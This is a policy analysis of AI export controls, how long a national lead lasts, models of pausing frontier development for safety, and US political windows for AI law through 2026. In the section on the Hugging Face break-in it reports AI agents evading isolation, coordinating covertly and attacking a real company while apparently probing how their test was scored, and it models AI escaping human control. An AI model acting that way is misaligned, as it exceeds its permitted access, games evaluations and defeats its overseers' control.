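But Chinese developers used the chips in the meantime. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories were built using Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could only rent or smuggle. If he is right, the gap in the controls helped produce models that their developers will still have after they lose access to the chips. Anyone can also keep a copy of the models with open weights.

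Holding back also requires the government to recognise the decisive moment and then act. A fast takeoff may not be obvious until late, as the previous section explained. Even when the problem was obvious, Washington took about 18 months to replace the leasing provision it had dropped, and it acted only when the Megaspeed scandal forced it to. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Relations with China could be just as delicate when the decisive moment arrives.

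A reserve is worth keeping for products that China cannot yet replace and that the United States can cut off quickly. It makes little sense for exported chips or machines, because American officials cannot switch them off once they are in China.

### Late rules and weak enforcement

Some compute got past export controls legally because BIS had not yet written a rule against it, and some moved illegally because nobody stopped it.

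| Gap | Open | Length | What would have closed it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 to November 2023 | 12 months | A different threshold |
| H20 | November 2023 to April 2025 | 17 months | A lower threshold |
| HBM | October 2022 to December 2024 | 26 months | An earlier rule |
| Foundry self-certification | January 2025 to November 2026 | 22 months | A narrower exemption |
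| Renting abroad | October 2022 to November 2026 | 49 months | An earlier rule |
| Smuggling | October 2022 onwards | Still open | Better enforcement |

Of the quantities we have estimates for, the two largest are the 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented in 2026 and the 660,000 they had obtained from smugglers by the end of 2025. On these figures, the lack of a rule on renting let through more compute than weak enforcement against smuggling did. The comparison is uncertain because the smuggling estimate ranges up to 1.6 million and the dates differ by almost a year.

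Renting and smuggling are also linked. National Law Review points out that companies had little reason to divert chips into China while they could apparently serve Chinese customers legally from neighboring countries. If BIS had banned renting in 2023, some of those customers would have turned to smugglers, and inspectors would have had more smuggling to find.

Investigations were already slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, but did not add the company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until late November 2026. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The company says it is compliant, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. An earlier rule would not have shortened this investigation, because sending the chips to China was already illegal.

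Weak enforcement can also weaken the case for acting early. In the base case of the earlier model, waiting is better as long as *h* is below 39%. Suppose poor enforcement halves both the benefit of a control and the benefit lost through delay, but the harm from a false alarm stays at 30 because China retaliates and allies resent the rule whether or not it works. Acting now is then worth 2 instead of 22, and the threshold rises to 89%. If the harm also halves, perhaps because companies lose fewer sales under a poorly enforced rule, the threshold stays at 39%. A government that cannot enforce a control should therefore hesitate to adopt it early, unless weak enforcement reduces the control's harms as much as its benefits.

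ChinaTalk's model of the new rule estimates how much later China would reach a given level of compute than it would without the rule. For every additional 10% of rented compute that enforcement stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. If that relationship is roughly linear, BIS would have to stop a little under 60% of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results.

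BIS expects about a hundred additional licence applications a year and has not published the factors it will use to judge them. Its first decisions before the February deadline should show whether it intends to stop most of the rented compute or to license it.

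## How long a technical lead lasts and when to spend it on safety

Export controls can lengthen a country's lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to pause or slow down while researchers work on safety. How long the leader can do this without losing the lead depends on how far behind its rivals are. Published figures for that gap range from about three months to about a year.

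### How far behind the rivals are

Most of these figures measure lag, which is how long ago the leader could first do what the follower can do now. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

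In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. Converting such a gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. For example, a gap of 20 points is four months if the leading score rises by 5 points a month, and ten months if it rises by 2.

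The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups. Epoch AI's open-weight figure includes American models such as Meta's Llama, so it can be smaller than the figure for China. The choice of tasks also matters, because developers prepare their models for well-known public tests, and a follower tends to look closer on those than on long or unfamiliar tasks. Outsiders can also mostly compare only released models. If an American company tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the gap between the release dates.

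A lead is the time a rival would need to catch up, and it can be longer than the rival's current lag. The economist Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. One likely reason is that followers learn from the leader's advances. They train on the answers of leading models, read about new methods and hire people who know them. Once the leader stops, there is soon nothing new to copy, and a rival with fewer chips has to make the remaining progress by itself.

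A single company's lead is shorter than its country's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. An American company that pauses alone for six months would probably lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one caught up. The United States can use its longer lead for safety only if a law or an agreement binds all American companies at once.

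### Spending a lead and saving it

A leader can stop for a short time or slow down for longer. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and gains on a slower leader in proportion to the slowdown. The leader could then stop for 12 months or run at half speed for 24. Either way, the rival would catch up, and the leader would be 12 months behind its original schedule.

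Slowing down and pausing are not equally safe ways to use a lead. Gan separates "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. State hazard accumulates over time, and step hazard with each gain in capability. A slowdown spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state hazard at every level of capability and removes no step hazard. A pause adds state hazard only at the level where the leader stops, which can be one where the danger is still low. In both cases, the extra time is normally worthwhile only if researchers learn something that makes later models safer.

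A leader that does not pause now cannot count on having the same lead next year. A rival might steal the trained parameters of the best model, find a better method or buy more chips. The leader would then have lost its lead without having used it to improve safety. If there were a 5% chance each month of losing the lead in one of these ways, there would be a 46% chance of losing it within a year.

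A lead could also grow. If AI begins to do most AI research, the leader will benefit first and might pull further ahead. A government that expects this has some reason to save its lead for later, when the same number of months would cover a much larger difference in capability. But it would be relying on the leader to keep its models secure when they are most worth stealing.

A pause doesn't use up a lead if the rival pauses too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on the inspectors' methods and access.

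### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them.

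In September, Amodei took up the idea in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, a September 2026 report by the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

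Gan reports that Amodei thinks slower capability gains could give safety researchers a year or two to test models, study how they work internally (interpretability) and get them to pursue the intended goals (alignment). But that is longer than any of the lags above, and the AI Futures Project thinks a rival could catch up with a halted leader in about a year. The American lead would therefore cover only the lower end of Amodei's range at best. Any more time would require rivals to slow down too, so global cooperation is essential to his plan. Accepting evaluators barely reduces a lead, so it is unsurprising that the companies agreed to that first.

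Gan lists four more specific options from the AI Futures Project for slowing a frontier company, along with what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Option | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | Whether anyone is training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
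| Older models for AI research | Researchers may use only models at least nine months old | Which models do the research |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's November outline is a milder version of the rule on older models. Minimum shares may be harder to enforce than they look, because safety and capability research can involve much the same work.

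A pause, a minimum share or an older research model fixes how compute is used, so the government knows roughly how long the delay will be but not how much safer it will make AI. A risk limit instead fixes the level of danger, and the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a risk limit chosen to cause a 12-month delay would cause a 25-month delay if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and a 52-month delay if it were a quarter as productive. A government with a one-year lead cannot promise to keep such a limit unless it knows something about how well safety research works.

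### What a month of pause is worth

Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which he defines as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Both figures are judgments he takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

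The danger at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the best model, *h* is the state hazard, and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. (This *h* is not the closing probability of the earlier model.) *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by the protection it gives. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from every later model. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total danger over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance.

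A short pause is then worth

*mA* − *w*

per month. *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still, which is the state hazard of the model that already exists. The leader gains by pausing as long as the new knowledge removes more future danger than the wait adds.

At the start of the period, with the usual effort on safety, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002. A month of pause therefore lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117, or about a twelfth. Later, there is less danger left for the new knowledge to reduce, and the existing model is more dangerous to keep running. Three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. From month 15.9, a pause with the usual safety effort does more harm than good.

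How much a company can gain from a lead depends on the lead's length and on what the company does with its compute in the meantime. The table shows the results of Gan's equations for pauses that begin at the first milestone, assuming that the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

| Length of pause | Research compute moves to safety | Usual safety effort | All compute serves customers |
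|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 months | 49% | 63% | 69% |
| 8 months | 28% | 51% | 63% |
| 12 months | 15% | 40% | 57% |

A four-month lead used fully for safety lowers the risk more than an eight-month lead with the usual effort. The last column corresponds to the AI Futures Project's temporary pause. The pause still lowers the risk because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by studying models already in use.

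The 40% is an input, taken from the AI Futures Project's judgment of what would happen if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause and chooses the productivity of safety research to match. If safety research were half as productive, the first column would look much like the second.

### When to start the pause

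Gan then asks whether the company should make more progress before it pauses. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and some of what researchers learn from early models might not apply to later ones. He tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety.

| Assumption | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
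|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting at once is best in the base case, and it remains best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. A long wait is better only if half of the early knowledge is also lost by the end of the period.

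Even then, starting at once raises the risk by only about 3 percentage points. The opposite mistake is worse, since by Gan's equations a company that waits until month 9.2 when the base case is true faces a risk of about 24% instead of 15%. A government that cannot tell which case it faces should therefore lean towards an early pause, unless it is fairly confident that early knowledge will fade.

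"At once" means at the first milestone, when AI can automate software engineering, not in December 2026. The model does not cover whether a government should slow development before that milestone.

The early pause also fails a stricter test, in which Gan limits danger to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, close to the AI Futures Project's example. The final model would exceed this limit even after a 12-month pause at the start. The pause would have to last 17.2 months to meet it.

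A company can make better use of the same year because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so after a year the company can repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it puts all its compute into safety during the pause, and all the compute left over from the schedule into safety afterwards, it stays within the limit as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

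If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the 12-month limit on delay. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit. Bringing it down to the limit takes at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety, or 30 months if the research is only 57% as productive. Only 30 months are available, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If the lead allowed only four months of delay, safety research would have to be at least 78% as productive as assumed.

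Growing compute may also reduce risk after a pause, though this effect is easier to dispute. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company resumes with four times as much compute and spends less time with each of the dangerous later models. This assumes that faster steps in capability are no more dangerous than slower ones. If they are more dangerous, the extra compute could make the period after the pause worse than if nobody had paused.

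Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe much lower. In surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10%. At 10%, the same early pause would leave a risk of about 1%. The best starting date would not change, but a year's delay would reduce the risk by 9 percentage points instead of 60, so the benefits that people lose by waiting would matter more. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule, and he represents the rival only by a fixed limit on delay.

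### Speed first, then a short pause

Those lost benefits are central to Bostrom's argument. He asks when developers should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count, which he calls a "person-affecting" view. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would let medicine keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years of life.

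When developers can also choose the date, each year of delay costs a living person a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes. In return, safety research lowers the risk of the launch. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. In this model, waiting stops being worthwhile when another year would lower the risk by less than roughly 2 percentage points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

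| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's waits are long, although some people quote him in favour of speed. Only the 8-month wait fits within a one-year lead. On his assumptions, anyone who puts the risk at 50% would need rivals to cooperate for at least eight months beyond that lead.

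Bostrom's argument for moving quickly comes from a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then slower progress. He therefore argues that developers should reach the capability quickly and pause before using it widely, often for months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, they should even speed up the earlier stage to reach this period of rapid progress sooner.

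In Gan's terms, Bostrom thinks *m* is highest near the end. This alone may not justify waiting, since a threefold rise in productivity did not change the best starting date in Gan's table. The rise Bostrom expects might be larger than threefold, but neither has evidence on its size.

Bostrom and Gan disagree more sharply about *w*, the danger of standing still. In Bostrom's main models, the danger from AI comes at launch, so the only harm from pausing just before it is the ordinary deaths during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a model can escape control without a wide launch, and a company that ran at full speed and paused just before the end would face about a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month of the pause. A late pause is therefore attractive only if the company can contain the model while studying it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which is some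 evidence against relying on containment, although the harm was very far from a catastrophe.

Online commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked the person-affecting view. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a very small chance of immortality. Another pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he sees the view as one part of a more plausible ethics, a part that deserves separate study, and does not consider it correct on its own. Another commenter defended the view as a fair description of how people behave, since they have fewer children than ever and spend little on the distant future.

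That defence may show that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but the model assumes they do not care at all. Even a small weight on future people could matter a lot, because there might be so many of them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be right when it makes extinction less likely. So for anyone who gives future people some weight, the model's waiting times are better treated as minimums, at least where delay makes AI safer.

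Bostrom lists many ways a pause can backfire, and some involve timing. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A temporary pause may also become permanent because whoever is in charge always prefers to wait a little longer. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until its lead is gone, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. With leads of only a few months, though, such a pause would usually be too short for the safety research he has in mind.

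### Time for everyone else to adapt

A lead also gives the rest of society time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in "Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse" (2025). The buffer starts when a capability first appears in a leading model and lasts until the capability is widespread. At first, only a few companies can afford to build such a model. As costs fall, more developers can match it, and eventually anyone can download an equivalent model.

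Toner argues that governments should use this period to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely, because control gets harder as costs fall. Ho and colleagues estimated in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year and $1.6 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

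The length of the buffer depends on the attacker's resources. A well-funded attacker may get a comparable model within months, while someone with an ordinary computer has to wait until a smaller model can do the same work. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this wait was 6 to 12 months for general performance. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, and synthetic DNA firms could use it to improve order screening. Both have to start early because their customers also need time to install the changes.

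Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines how withholding a model's weights to create a buffer affects well-funded attackers, opportunistic attackers and the many organisations that defend themselves. Well-funded attackers can steal the weights, copy the model's behaviour or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders have no such alternatives, so withholding may delay them more than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

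His example assumes that well-funded attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Releasing the weights at the start would have helped a larger share of defenders than of well-funded attackers by that date. But a release is irreversible, and it gives nearly the whole capability to opportunistic attackers, who seldom have another way to get it. The well-funded attackers' faster access is therefore a reason to doubt that withholding helps, but it is not enough to justify a release.

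Commey compares four policies: permanent control by the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. Early access helps only if defenders have put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)],

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years.

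Suppose attackers need six months on average, which is about what the UK AI Security Institute's lag on cyber tasks suggests. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Average time defenders need | 6 months of early access | 1 year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 49% | 54% | 55% |
| 1 year | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 years | 14% | 18% | 20% |

A developer gains little by extending early access from six months to a year, and almost nothing after that, because by then attackers have probably found another route. Faster deployment helps much more. In Commey's extreme case, attackers need three months and defenders need two years, so a year of early access succeeds 11% of the time.

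Withholding a model's weights can leave defenders worse off than an early release would have if they do not use the delay. They go without the model while some attackers have an equivalent, and the weights then become public anyway. The clearest case is when a hostile state already has a substitute, because withholding takes nothing away from that state. It is then worthwhile only if stopping other attackers and avoiding an irreversible release outweigh what defenders lose.

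Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best option is to give defenders early access for 1.72 years. He warns against taking that length as advice, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. The best option also changes with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. When he widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for permanent control rose to 32%. These shares depend on which combinations he chose to test, so they are not probabilities.

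His model also fixes the length of early access in advance. A real developer could track how many defenders have installed protection and adjust the release date. If installation is slow, paying for engineers to help hospitals and small software projects would probably protect more people than another six months of secrecy.

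## How political windows for AI laws open and close

A pause that binds all the leading American AI companies would probably need a federal law. Congress is rarely ready to pass one, so people who favour such a law often warn that a policy window is about to close. Enough time has passed to check whether some of those warnings were right.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), he treated noticing problems, working out solutions and choosing between them as separate "streams" that can run in any order. A window opens when the streams come together. Kingdon rejected the idea that politicians first notice a problem, officials then work out solutions and politicians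 finally choose the best one.

In the problem stream, politicians take only a few of the issues competing for their attention seriously at any time. A dramatic event can push an issue forward, but the attention may not last unless the event confirms a worry people already had. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups revise proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the public. In the politics stream, public mood and lobbying affect whether the people in power have the motive and the opportunity to act, though often only an election changes this.

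Most political windows close before anyone has used them. Political attention shifts faster than proposals can be developed, so a proposal usually has to exist before the window opens. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" keep one ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Politicians may not give a problem sustained attention until they know a solution exists.

Political windows close for several reasons. According to SuperSummary's study guide, participants may feel they have dealt with the issue, or may try and fail to get action. An election can also remove a measure's supporters, an industry can lobby against it, another crisis can take up legislators' time, or a legislature can pass a law that blocks later ones. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window can close before a good solution has enough evidence behind it, which is the danger for a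 government that waits to learn more.

Kingdon's account explains past windows better than it predicts new ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that researchers have applied it hundreds of times, but that critics find its concepts loosely defined and inconsistently measured. Once a law has passed, it is clear that a window was open. Before then, the account helps identify what is missing, but it doesn't give the probability that a window will close.

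### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic published "The case for targeted regulation", which urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months because the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. The company wanted narrow rules that would require developers to publish their safety policies and give them reasons to follow those policies. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backup.

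When the eighteen months ended in April 2026, Congress had not passed the law that was Anthropic's first choice, but Anthropic had got much of its backup plan. California and New York had enacted transparency laws for frontier developers, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union had begun to apply its obligations for general-purpose models, which it had adopted before Anthropic wrote.

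The eighteen-month deadline looks reasonable as a forecast about danger. Anthropic announced Mythos in the month the deadline expired, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three months later. Anthropic probably meant the deadline this way, because it wrote about preventing risks before they appear. It would have been wrong as a forecast about politics, since AI legislation had much more support in Congress in November 2026 than at any time during the eighteen months. The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse, but a government can lose its chance to prevent a harm just as it becomes willing to pass a law.

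### Federal politics from 2023 to early 2026

ChatGPT made AI a recognised problem in Washington. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held private forums with executives and researchers. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

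Congress was interested in regulating AI but had no detailed bill with broad support. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that a bipartisan Senate group led by Schumer recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Little came of this; by then much of the urgency had gone, and the group had written recommendations instead of a law.

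Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after the order was issued. A president can issue such an order without Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily, so it does little to protect a policy after the political window closes.

Opponents of regulation then had a window of their own. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge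 them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace much of the states' AI legislation. Windows can therefore also reopen for measures that advocates of regulation thought they had defeated.

### A weaker order after Mythos

Mythos changed the administration's position within two months. In May, officials drafted an order to request government access to developers' most capable models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it late that month but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026). The version he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days.

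Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the cut from 90 days, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the result. Participation is voluntary. The industry seems to have reduced the access the government gained, measured in days, by two-thirds, but it did not close the window. The president still restored a version of the safety review he had abolished seventeen months earlier.

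### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

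The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) explains. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

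The break-in confirmed a worry many people already had, and in Kingdon's account such confirmation makes attention more likely to last. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

### Why Congress left without acting

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most developed was probably the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced on 23 July. They had published a draft in June, before the break-in. The bill would make the largest developers report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic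 risk" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

Congress lacked time and agreement. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR report. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. Members also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, and Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

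Democrats had another reason to let the session end. They expected to win at least one chamber in November, so they could hope for a better bill by waiting four months, until January. Waiting had clear option value for them, and they had little reason to fear that the issue would disappear by then. But they could not gain the presidency by waiting, and a Republican Congress might have found it easier to get Trump's signature on a bill in September than a Democratic one would in 2027.

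Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, hoped the Senate would unanimously approve his bill for a company-controlled "kill switch", but thought a broader AI bill was unlikely even in the weeks after the elections. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only action Congress could plausibly take in time was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs. These predictions were right about the autumn, but the elections seven weeks later produced a Congress more willing to regulate AI.

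### The White House accord

On 29 September, with Congress about to leave, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord needed no vote in Congress. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them.

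The companies promised to set up internal controls that track what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with outside auditors and form an independent committee to supervise the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists these commitments and reports that Trump called the accord, which has no legal force, "morally binding".

Trump followed it in October with a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this group of officials. The force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

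On 3 December, the group met the companies and they agreed on dates. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

An accord like this could close a window by persuading politicians that they have dealt with the problem. There is little sign of that so far, since AI was a major issue in the elections five weeks later and members of Congress have kept writing bills. The accord could even make a later law easier to apply, because a statute requiring auditors and incident teams would take less time to implement if six companies already had them. That depends on the quality of the auditors, whom the companies currently hire themselves.

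### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

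The 56% result is weaker evidence of support for AI safety laws because the question combined AI with data centres. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and some of the 56% were probably thinking about electricity bills. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) also cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, with no mention of data centres.

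Democrats still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund and delay, but probably cannot enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature. His earlier executive orders also remain in force.

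Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the veto because only fairly light rules can survive it. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks Congress would otherwise go too far. However, the veto blocks strict rules even when they are well designed, and the light rules that survive may still be badly written.

Congress does not need the president's consent to take steps that could produce evidence for a later law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they can back such requests with subpoenas. Members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess incidents as they happen.

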